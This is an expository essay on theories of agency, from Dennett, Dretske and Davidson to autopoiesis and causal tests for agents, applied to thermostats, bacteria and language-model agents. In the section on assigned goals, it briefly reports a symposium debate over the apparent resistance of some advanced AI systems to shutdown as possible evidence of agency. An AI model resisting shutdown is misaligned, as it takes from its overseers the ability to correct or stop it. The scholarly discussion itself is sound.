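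Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter rule, which he called a unity condition. Roughly, we should explain behaviour by beliefs and goals only where they unite cases that no single mechanism covers. One mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. A hungry cat may wait, climb or dig to get at a mouse, and these behaviours have the goal in common rather than a mechanism.

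A harder case is a machine that behaves perfectly but only looks up its answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a computer that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. A similar table for software repair could hold the right next command for every possible history of files and test results. We could predict the machine's behavior from the intentional stance as well as we predict a skilled programmer's, yet it seems to have no mind.

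Dennett replied that such a machine is impossible in practice because it would need too many entries. A repair with fifty steps, each with only a hundred possible outcomes, would have 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible histories, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Anything small enough to exist has to pick out what matters in a situation and reuse it in others. So when the intentional stance keeps predicting a system's behaviour in new circumstances, that is good evidence that the system has an internal organisation we can reasonably call representation.

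This reply works well against worries about actual machines. Menace, which has a matchbox for each position, works because noughts and crosses has so few positions. But the reply does not answer Block's point about the concept of belief. If the giant table existed, it would be a believer by Dennett's definition, and people who find that absurd will conclude that belief depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

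### Dretske on meaning and learning

Fred Dretske's account adds a possible requirement, that a state inside the system must represent something and cause behaviour *because of* what it represents. Something can have a meaning and still cause effects that don't depend on that meaning. In Dretske's example, a soprano's high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

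According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Dretske argued in 1999 that agency requires only the capacity to represent the world, which is roughly a matter of having responses learned from experience. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The bend indicates the temperature, which explains why an engineer connected the strip to the heating, but not why the strip, once connected, closes the switch. By contrast, a bird that falls ill after eating a foul-tasting butterfly may learn to avoid butterflies with the same markings. An internal state that indicates those markings now makes the bird turn away, and it came to do so because it indicated them when the bird fell ill.

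The bacterium fails this test, because natural selection set up its responses in its ancestors. The vacuum cleaner probably fails too. It learns the layout of the room, but its designers decided in advance how the map would guide it. The programmer passes easily. A language-model agent is a hard case. Nobody connected its internal states to its outputs by hand, and training strengthened the connections that produced better results, which resembles what happened to the bird. But the training normally ends before the agent starts the task, and its developers chose what counted as better. Dretske's distinction does not by itself settle whether this is the system's own learning or an indirect form of engineering.

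One drawback of the learning requirement is that unlearned behaviour, such as a spider spinning its first web, does not count as action. Another is that it makes agency depend on history. If a perfect duplicate of the experienced bird came together by chance, it would avoid the same butterflies for the same physical reasons, but on Dretske's account its first avoidance would not be an action. Many people will think the two birds are doing the same thing.

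Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also give learning a central place. They do not require beliefs and desires, a requirement they think would exclude most animals. They define an agent as a system that things can be "up to" and whose actions reflect its individual experience. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. Single cells do not qualify, because their reactions depend on what kind of cell they are rather than on what each has experienced. They concluded that the language models of the time did not qualify either.

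### Davidson on belief and language

Davidson set the requirement much higher, arguing that only a creature with language can have beliefs. On his view, to believe something one must grasp that one might be wrong, and this takes the concept of belief. In his example, a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised because he notices the difference between what he thought and how things are. Davidson held that a creature can get this idea of a truth independent of its own thoughts only by communicating with others.

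This and his theory of action together imply that no animal without language ever acts. Critics can accept that an agent must be able to correct its mistakes but deny that doing so requires a concept of belief. Elisabeth Camp and Eli Shupe suggest that an animal may keep track of its own states without representing them as states. A dog that digs in the wrong place, stops and tries somewhere else has corrected a mistake, whether or not it can think about its own thinking.

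Language-model agents have plenty of language, but it is doubtful whether they have the other things Davidson's argument requires. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) concluded that no artificial system met Davidson's standard, on the grounds that its representations come from its developers rather than from the system itself. This reasoning is more convincing for a program whose developers wrote each rule than for one whose states developed in training. But producing sentences about belief does not show that a system has the concept of belief, which is what Davidson's argument was about.

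The four accounts give very different answers to the question of which systems have beliefs:

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Robot vacuum cleaner | Programmer | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Yes, three | Yes, a few | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its assertions and actions fit together |
| Dennett | Barely | Barely | Yes, modestly | Yes | Yes, as far as the predictions succeed |
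| Dretske | No | No | Probably not | Yes | Depends on whether training counts as its own learning |
| Davidson | No | No | No | Yes | Disputed |

### Agency without mental representation

The other possibility is that agency doesn't require beliefs at all. The case for this begins with animals and infants. We say that a squirrel is digging because it wants nuts, but Kim Sterelny has argued that a *drive*, a simpler mechanism that pushes an animal towards food without representing food as a goal, can sometimes replace a desire in such explanations. If the squirrel turned out to have only drives, few people would deny that it was digging.

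A further reason is that human beings evolved from animals without language, and every adult was once an infant. If neither animals nor infants act, it is hard to see how the full human capacity for action could have developed. Helen Steward adds that children seem to recognise agents before they ascribe beliefs to anyone, which suggests that our basic idea of an agent is the less demanding one. Longin looks for something in between, and describes a creature that registers where an object is and then acts as if it were still there. If someone has moved the object, the creature can go to the wrong place without having anything as elaborate as a belief with the structure of a sentence.

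Adults also do much without apparent thought, such as changing gear or improvising jazz. Some philosophers argue that a driver responds directly to the road, and that representing each small adjustment separately would be clumsy and slow. Defenders of the standard theory answer that beliefs and intentions need not be conscious, and that learned routines can handle the details. The driver changes gear without thinking, but she is on the road because she intends to get to work. Long-term plans are a problem for the most radical position, which is that no agency needs representation. It is hard to explain how next spring's trip to Paris can affect what someone does in autumn unless something in them represents it.

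These arguments make it hard to treat Davidson's theory as an account of all agency. It does much better as an account of intentional agency only, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves room for simpler kinds. But those who accept a simpler kind still have to explain why the bacterium has it and a forest fire does not. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that even a bacterium regulates its interactions with its surroundings by its own norm, and they think that artificial systems have no such norm. Longin applies the same conditions and finds that every AI system meets them, because each has a goal that its developers gave it. They disagree about what makes a goal the system's own, which can't be settled by asking whether the system has beliefs or desires.

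## Must an agent maintain itself and have goals of its own?

A bacterium starves if it finds no sugar, but a thermostat is unharmed if the room stays cold. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference explains what makes a goal a system's own. On their view, a system that must act to keep existing has something at stake, so its activity can go well or badly by a standard that no one outside it had to set.

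### Systems that produce themselves

The philosopher Hans Jonas asked what makes an organism the same thing over time. A stone lasts because its matter stays where it is, but a cell continually replaces its matter, so only its organisation can last, and only for as long as the cell keeps working to renew it. Jonas wrote of metabolism in 1968 that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal", in a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote. He thought artefacts have an identity too, but only because people remember and agree on what they are.

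In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave this idea a more technical form. They called a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes whose products keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates the idea with a very simple protocell, a precursor of a living cell, that runs on three reactions:

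- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is the material of the membrane. Each cycle starts with one molecule of A and ends with two, so the reactions keep themselves supplied. The membrane decays, so B has to produce M fast enough to replace it. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the cell does not burst, but fast enough that the cycle does not run down. These limits follow from what the network needs to continue, not from anyone's choice, and Barandiaran thinks this is enough to give the network norms.

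Kauffman, who took the swimming bacterium as his model case, held that an agent must reproduce itself and complete at least one thermodynamic work cycle. This means using a source of energy to do work and returning to a state from which it can do so again. In a cell, reactions that release energy drive others that would not happen on their own, and some of this work builds structures, such as membranes, that channel the next release of energy. A steam engine completes work cycles but is not an agent by this definition, because it cannot reproduce. Requiring reproduction seems too strict, though, since a mule is sterile but acts as deliberately as a horse. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent maintain itself, not that it reproduce.

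Self-maintenance alone is not enough either. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, and a hurricane sustains its own pattern for a while. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) asks how a bacterium differs from these and reports an answer from Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of Barandiaran's co-authors. Di Paolo thinks an agent must also be *adaptive*, meaning that it can improve its situation, because a system can produce itself and still be unable to compensate when conditions worsen. Barandiaran points out that a tornado can do nothing to keep itself from disappearing when the weather changes.

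### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues tried to define agency without relying on words like "sensing" and "goal", which most earlier definitions had left unexplained. They began with a description they hoped nobody would dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They then worked out what this requires.

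Barandiaran and colleagues think an agent must be a distinct system, a condition they call *individuality*. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts are bolted together, but people usually call the whole thing an agent because it does something its designer wants. Barandiaran and colleagues think an agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, partly because an observer who drew the boundary would need a boundary too.

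The system must also be the source of what it does. This condition, called *interactional asymmetry*, is hard to define because physical interactions go both ways. Kauffman and others treated the agent as the thing that gathers and channels the energy for the action. This works for a bacterium that turns its own flagella, but not for a gliding bird, since the wind supplies most of the energy.

Another approach is to measure statistical influence, counting the system as the source if changes inside it regularly precede changes outside it and help to predict them. But such measures usually rely on the assumptions that the statistics stay the same over time and that the interactions are only weakly non-linear. They are also hard to apply to the diver on the cliff. The physical difference between the diver and the person who slips lasts only a split second, so a researcher might need records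 of many nearly identical falls to detect it.

Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent *modulates* its interaction with the environment. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment, and *Q* the set of conditions that determine how they affect each other. In slightly simplified notation, their equations are:

- d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
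- Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), during an interval *T*

The equations for *S* and *E* have the same form, and each changes in a way that depends on both, so the equations alone do not identify *S* as the agent. The asymmetry comes from Δ*p*, the change that the system's own state makes to *p*, a parameter that stands for some of the conditions in *Q*. The environment typically does not change these conditions. The system changes them only during the interval *T*, so an agent does not have to be in control all the time.

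While the diver stands on the cliff, the ground holds her up. Her muscle movements (changes in *S*) remove this constraint (a change in *p*), and gravity then pulls her down. The same movements a few metres back from the edge would only make her hop, so what she does also depends on the rest of *Q*. The gliding bird fits as well, because its slight wing movements alter how the wind acts on it, even though the wind supplies the force.

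This improves on energy and statistics, but Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a change in a parameter or as an ordinary interaction between variables. The equations don't fully separate the dive from the slip either, because a sliding foot also changes what is holding the body up.

The slip lacks *normativity*. The system must modulate the interaction to satisfy a norm that arises from the system itself. It isn't enough for an observer to judge the behaviour adequate by the observer's own standards.

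Barandiaran and colleagues applied the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
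| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes, it keeps the kitten's temperature within safe limits | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism regulates its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten gets what it needs without doing anything to get it, like a patient during an operation. The person's body produces the tremor, but the tremor does not serve any norm of theirs.

### The definition and some hard cases

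A list of conditions does not explain what kind of system could meet them, so Barandiaran and colleagues also describe one. In their short version, an agent is "an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps to sustain itself by doing so. In more detail, a system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling *C* with its environment if:

- *S* is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the network;
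- *S* needs certain conditions in order to continue, and these depend in turn on the environment;
- *S* alters the constraints on *C* in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes that make up *S*.

The environment consists of the outside processes that can affect *S* and that *S* can affect. Whether *S* is an agent depends on which coupling is considered, so the kitten can be passive while its mother warms it and an agent when it crawls towards her.

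A forest fire is a good test, since the definitions from computer science had trouble excluding it. The heat releases flammable gases from the wood, and the burning gases produce more heat, so each process would stop without the other. The fire also dries out the trees ahead, which helps it to continue. Taken literally, the definition might include it. But Barandiaran and colleagues add that an agent must compensate for deviations from its norm, which a fire does not do. A fire burns less when fuel runs low, whereas a bacterium tumbles sooner and tries another direction when the sugar around it runs low. This seems the best answer so far to what distinguishes the bacterium from the fire.

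However, it is not obvious that real bacteria qualify. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, note that biologists since the 1960s had mostly studied this kind of swimming as independent of metabolism, and that every available simulation made the same assumption. If a sensor controls the flagella by a fixed rule, whatever state the rest of the cell is in, the swimming is more like a reflex. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open, but they also argue that a part that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the system's current state, acts on the system as an outside constraint. This explains why the bacterium in their table is one whose metabolism regulates its swimming. A paradigm case that depends on a disputed point of biochemistry is awkward, but biologists can check the claim.

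On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, the thermostat is not an agent because it does not sustain itself and a person sets its target. They say researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function someone else has fixed. But they consider being alive sufficient for agency, not necessary. The processes in the network could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits.

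### A self-maintaining habit in a simulated robot

*Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* (Egbert, 2018) applied the definition to something that has no metabolism, a simple simulated robot. The robot's controller keeps a changeable record of what its sensors and motors have done, and uses this record to determine how the motor activity should change at each moment. Going through a sequence of sensor and motor states makes the robot more likely to go through a similar sequence again. Some patterns of behaviour therefore keep themselves going, much as habits do, as long as the robot repeats them often enough.

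Egbert argued that certain structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals, and that they can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them stay viable. To clarify what kind of adaptation this was, Egbert compared it with two kinds of bacterial swimming, one regulated by metabolism and one independent of it.

The candidate for agency here is the habit rather than the robot. The habit extends across the controller, the robot's body and the surroundings, and the robot would still exist if the habit disappeared. The result supports the claim that individuality does not require chemistry. A critic could object that the habit's norm comes from the programmers, because they wrote the rule that strengthens repeated behaviour. But the bacterium's norms also depend on laws it did not create, those of chemistry. It seems fairer to say that the programmers supplied the physics of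 a small world and the habit's needs follow from it.

### Language models, condition by condition

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the same three conditions to systems like ChatGPT. They concluded that language models do not meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, and only partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry.

On individuality, they argue that people build and maintain the model, while the model's own activity does not produce it or even directly affect it. They also find it hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the system, the trained operations that transform the text, or the hardware. But the hardware works the same way whatever it is computing.

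On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model is not at risk of falling apart if it answers badly. Its standard of success came from training, in which an external procedure measured its errors and adjusted the model to reduce them. Human writing reflects people's purposes, so a model trained on it produces text with the structure of purposeful activity. They call this "purpose-structured" and distinguish it from having a purpose.

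They also say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, although it can often find the mistake when asked. This is the weakest part of their case. They note that developers now often build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, and a coding agent can try another repair after a failed test without being asked. But their argument doesn't need this claim, because even a thermostat corrects errors, and on the biological view an error must also make some difference to the system that corrects it.

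Language models do better on asymmetry. A model on its own retains nothing between prompts, so Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves himself to act. They accept that adding memory, planning and tools, and feeding its outputs back in, makes the system more of a source of its own interactions, but they still deny that it is a genuine agent because it lacks individuality and norms of its own.

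Barandiaran still held this view in May 2026. Facal reports that he argued at the IVADO symposium that genuine agents actively maintain themselves and that certain outcomes matter to them. He suggested that current AI is better understood as "intelligence without agency", reversing Luciano Floridi's description of such systems as agency without intelligence. His view does not depend on how well systems perform, so the much greater abilities of newer systems do not count against it.

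At the symposium, Clémence Bergerot applied almost the same three conditions to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain more reward. She found rudimentary forms of all three, limited because designers specify the system's goals and boundary. She considers this a low degree of agency, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues would say that a norm imposed from outside does not count at all.

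### Do assigned goals count?

At the symposium, Cossette-Lefebvre objected that AI systems get their goals from outside. Jeff Sebo cautioned there against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, since biology and upbringing shape humans too. People do not choose to get hungry, for example. If goals from outside didn't count, hardly anyone would have goals of their own.

This is a good reply to Cossette-Lefebvre, but it doesn't show that language-model agents meet the normativity condition. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms come from society, but they require the individual to internalise the norm and act by it, and they add that success or failure affects the individual. If the programmer never fixes anything, she may lose her job, and perhaps her sense of being good at it, whereas a language-model agent's session ends much the same way whether or not it fixes the bug.

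Companies replace models that fail too often, but this is only something that happens to a model unless the model also regulates its behaviour in a way that helps to keep it going. The symposium's audience raised a possible example of such regulation, the apparent resistance of some advanced systems to being shut down. Facal reports that some participants thought this behaviour might indicate an emerging form of agency, while others said that behaviour alone does not justify attributing desires. On the biological view, it would also matter whether the resistance helps to sustain the processes that produce it or is only a step in an assigned task.

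Another reply is that running agents affect their own later inputs, which helps with interactional asymmetry. When a coding agent edits a file, it changes its environment, *E*. When it installs a new tool or writes notes that later sessions load, it arguably changes *p*, the conditions under which it will interact. So a language-model agent plausibly meets this condition. But affecting later inputs doesn't help it meet the other two conditions, since even a tremor that spills a cup of tea changes what the person sees and feels next.

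People could also build a system that maintains itself. It would meet the individuality condition, and it might also meet the normativity condition if failure threatened its continued existence. This possibility counts against the idea that artificial agency is impossible, though it does not support counting current language-model agents as agents. Most of the writers considered here do not claim that artificial agency is impossible. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of genuine digital agency. Tomczyk expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever creates one, would be functionally indistinguishable from an organism without being biologically alive.

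It is not clear how much self-maintenance is enough for agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger when its battery is low can drive only because it has charge, and it has charge only because it drives to the charger. These processes sustain each other, and the machine changes its behaviour when they are in danger. A defender of the biological view can object that the designers fixed the battery level at which it turns back, and that a machine with a flat battery is only off and will work again once recharged. The second objection is weak because some bacteria spend years as dormant spores, so being able to stop and restart cannot rule out agency. A better objection is that the vacuum cleaner never makes or repairs any of its parts. A machine that did would be much harder to build.

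Hunger strikes also pose a problem for the claim that agents must maintain themselves, because a hunger striker is plainly acting and is destroying their own body by doing so. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that people maintain habits and a psychological identity as well as a metabolism, and that these can have norms of their own. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that asserts its identity through specific actions. On this account, the hunger striker is maintaining a commitment, even though doing so destroys their body.

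This is plausible, but it makes machines harder to exclude. If a self-sustaining pattern of commitments is enough for agency, a language-model agent might support one by writing notes about how it works, following them in the next session and then revising them. Someone who denies that this is agency could not just point out that the system has no metabolism. They would have to show that the pattern is not really at risk, or that it does nothing to keep itself going. Counting only metabolism would exclude software much more easily, but it would also mean that the hunger strike is not an action.

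## Can an experiment show that a system is an agent?

Under McCarthy's test, an action is deliberate if the output would have been different with different intentions. This is hard to test because the experimenter has to find the intentions first. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a related test that avoids this problem. The experimenter leaves the system's goals alone, changes the effects of its actions, and sees whether it acts differently. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

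A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would set them differently if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe completely, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the firm as an agent and treat the rock's fit as an accident. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) has since adopted their definition for AI systems. It uses the name "functional agency" because the definition concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

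### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse has to choose before it knows where the cheese is.

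If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It may arrive on the right and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left and find the cheese there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance is 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it goes left. The experimenter can then move the cheese, make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, or do both:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
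|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that is trying to get the cheese should go left after either change alone, but right after both. A mouse that always goes right out of habit does equally well in the original set-up, and an experimenter can tell the two apart only by changing something.

The mouse also needs a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting it in the same situation many times, so that it can learn from earlier rounds. If the experimenter moved the cheese in a single round without warning, even a determined mouse would go the wrong way. This makes negative results hard to interpret, because a system that fails to adapt may just not know about the change.

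### How the algorithms find decisions and goals

We can then turn such experiments into a diagram. The mouse's choice *D* affects its position *X*, which affects whether it gets the cheese, *U*, so we write *D* → *X* → *U*. A row of three dominoes has the same structure, so these arrows do not show that there is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of *X* is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of *U* is how likely the cheese is to be on each side, and the mechanism of *D* is the mouse's decision rule. Their first algorithm changes one variable or mechanism at a time, holds all but one of the others fixed, and draws an arrow to the remaining one if it responds. The mouse's decision rule changes when the slipperiness of the ice or the likely location of the cheese changes, so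 the algorithm draws arrows from the mechanisms of *X* and *U* to the mechanism of *D*. In the row of dominoes, changing how the last domino responds to a push has no effect on how the first one falls, so there are no such arrows.

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it only wants the cheese. Two more experiments bring this out:

- The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the ice mattered only as a means.
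- The experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to its position. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese, because nothing it does makes any difference. If it adapted anyway, it would be responding for some reason other than the consequences of its choice.

An arrow between two mechanisms is *terminal* if it remains when the experimenter cuts off the later effects of the variable that the system is adapting to, but disappears when the experimenter cuts off the effects of the system's own choice. The second algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads to its mechanism, and as a *utility* (something the agent values for its own sake) if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. In this example, the only terminal arrow goes from the mechanism of *U* to the mechanism of *D*, so the algorithm correctly identifies *D* as the decision and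 *U* as the utility. It also treats each group of decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows as one agent.

The causal test can reveal incentives that an ordinary diagram does not show. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommendation system should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of past users. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the model would change, and so would the policy the system learned. By the causal test, the system's influence on opinions could therefore still be goal-directed, although the original diagram seemed to rule this out.

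### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions, which are roughly as follows:

- Each agent's decisions affect something it values, and separate agents value separate things.
- Every agent learns of each change and responds in the best way available to it.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
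- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading to them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

Real mice do not always respond in the best way, and real experimenters cannot change everything. The algorithm can still find a decision if the experimenter can change which policy is best and the agent can respond, but it may also label other things as decisions. Kenton and colleagues also give two cases that break the first assumption. If a person and a robot assistant share the same goal, the algorithm treats them as one agent. If an agent's decision affects something another agent values but nothing it values itself, the algorithm fails to identify the first agent as an agent.

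The fourth assumption limits what the proof shows about agency. The assumption is, in effect, that only decisions adapt in the way the test detects. Given that, the algorithms can identify which parts of a system are decisions, but they cannot show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent. That claim is part of the definition, and someone could reject it. Barandiaran and colleagues, for instance, could accept every experimental result about a cheese-seeking robot and still deny that it is an agent, because finding the cheese does not affect whether the robot continues to exist.

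### Thermostats, frozen policies and conversations

To test whether a thermostat is an agent, we can replace the heater it controls with a device that cools the room. The thermostat will keep turning the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Correcting the temperature under normal conditions was enough for Franklin and Graesser to call it an agent, but Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent on its own, because it doesn't change its rule when the rule stops working. However, if its designers had known about the cooling device, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

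Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process passes the test because retraining the system in a changed environment would produce a different policy. The learned policy generally fails because it is "frozen" after training. They regard this as an insight into where simple agents get much of their goal-directedness.

A bacterium that swims by a fixed rule is like the thermostat. If sugar became poisonous, the bacterium would keep swimming towards it, although natural selection might eventually produce bacteria that avoided it. A bacterium whose metabolism regulates its swimming might pass the test by itself, since it could respond when a chemical stopped nourishing it. It is odd to call the first bacterium an agent only in combination with natural selection, but people who accept the verdict on the thermostat should probably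 accept this one too.

A language model is also usually frozen after training, but a language-model agent can change what it does during a conversation. Suppose a user tells a coding agent that the project's test program has a bug and prints "fail" when a test passes and "pass" when it fails. If the agent starts leaving alone the code that produces "fail", it has adapted to a change in what its actions lead to, without any retraining. Whether its policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. The policy is the same if it is the fixed function from the whole prompt to the next output, because only the input is different, but it has changed if it is the rule by which the agent responds to test results in this session.

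The second reading seems fairer. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because people usually adapt when told about a change, and they mention ordinary language as an easy way to tell them. They don't ask whether some deeper rule in a person's brain stays the same. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) also counts a system as adapting if it does well in a changed environment without retraining. The paper represents such a system as a single policy that takes the change as an input, which reasonably describes a frozen model that reads about the change in its prompt.

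A language-model agent may pass the causal test within a conversation even if the model inside it is frozen. One good response would not show this, because the agent might be reacting to the wording of the message. The experimenter could describe the same change in several ways, or make it silently and let the agent discover it from the results. The experimenter could also tell the agent that its edits no longer affect the tests, in which case it should stop adjusting its edits to the test results. An agent that adapted to some changes and not others would be an agent only in some respects, like a robot vacuum cleaner that plans around a moved chair but can't cope if someone swaps its wheels.

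### Goals and mechanisms as competing explanations

When an observer can only watch a system, one option is the test proposed in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which needs only a record of the system's inputs and outputs. Drawing on Dennett, the paper compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* explanation gives a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an *agent* explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what is best for achieving it.

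They illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but saying that a stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a high level, contains a network that chooses moves by a fixed calculation. Describing the calculation takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while saying that the network wants to win is very simple.

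Orseau and colleagues make the comparison exact with Bayes' rule. They start by treating the two kinds of explanation as equally likely. Suppose the agent explanations taken together give the observed behaviour a probability of 1/100, and the device explanations give it a probability of 1/900. The probability that the system is an agent is then

(1/100) ÷ (1/100 + 1/900) = 0.9.

Both probabilities are small, as they would be for any long and specific sequence of actions, but only their ratio matters.

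They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. This gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules, and the calculation also allowed occasional departures from a rule. An agent aimed for one of the balloons and could make mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better explanation. I have rounded the figures and calculated the last column from them.

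| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Almost 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Almost 0 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Almost 1 |
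| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

In the second row, the difference of 6.85 means that the path is about 940 times as probable on the agent explanation as on the device explanation. The blue balloon shows that an agent need not be efficient. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. Without that, the agent figure rises to 92.14 and the device explanation becomes the better one, although the path is the same. The answer therefore depends on which agents and devices the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues describe the resulting probability as subjective.

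The random path shows another limit. The method favours the device explanation by 0.92 to 0.08, but guessing that all four moves are equally likely would score 138.63, which is better than either explanation. A high probability of being a device may only mean that the device explanation fits poorly and the goal explanation fits worse.

Kenton and colleagues object that the method doesn't work when a system has very few possible behaviours, since a goal can hardly simplify the description of a single choice between left and right. They also object that it considers only what the system does, so it might wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The rock seems a weak example, because "it stays where it is" is at least as simple as any goal. AlphaGo's network is a better example. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would keep playing for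 more territory. It therefore fails the causal test, but the method would strongly favour the agent explanation if applied to records of its earlier games.

### How much a goal improves prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues criticise the causal test, which two of them had worked on, for leaving open what makes something a mechanism. The same mouse can appear in a diagram with or without separate mechanisms, and the earlier algorithm finds an agent only in the diagram that has them. They propose a measure that comes in degrees, based on how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

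In their example, there is no ice, and the mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. To predict the mouse's choice, they assume that it favours the better option to some degree but is otherwise as random as possible. The probability of each option is then proportional to exp(*β* × value), where *β* measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If *β* is 0, the mouse chooses at random. If *β* is ln 2, the odds are 2 to ½ in favour of the cheese, which matches the mouse's probability of 0.8.

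They score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened:

- Assuming the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Guessing at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The goal improves the score by 0.19, which is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores the same, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Doubling all the values makes no difference, and a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. The maximum increases with the number of decisions and options, so a higher score on a larger task does not necessarily mean a system is more goal-directed.

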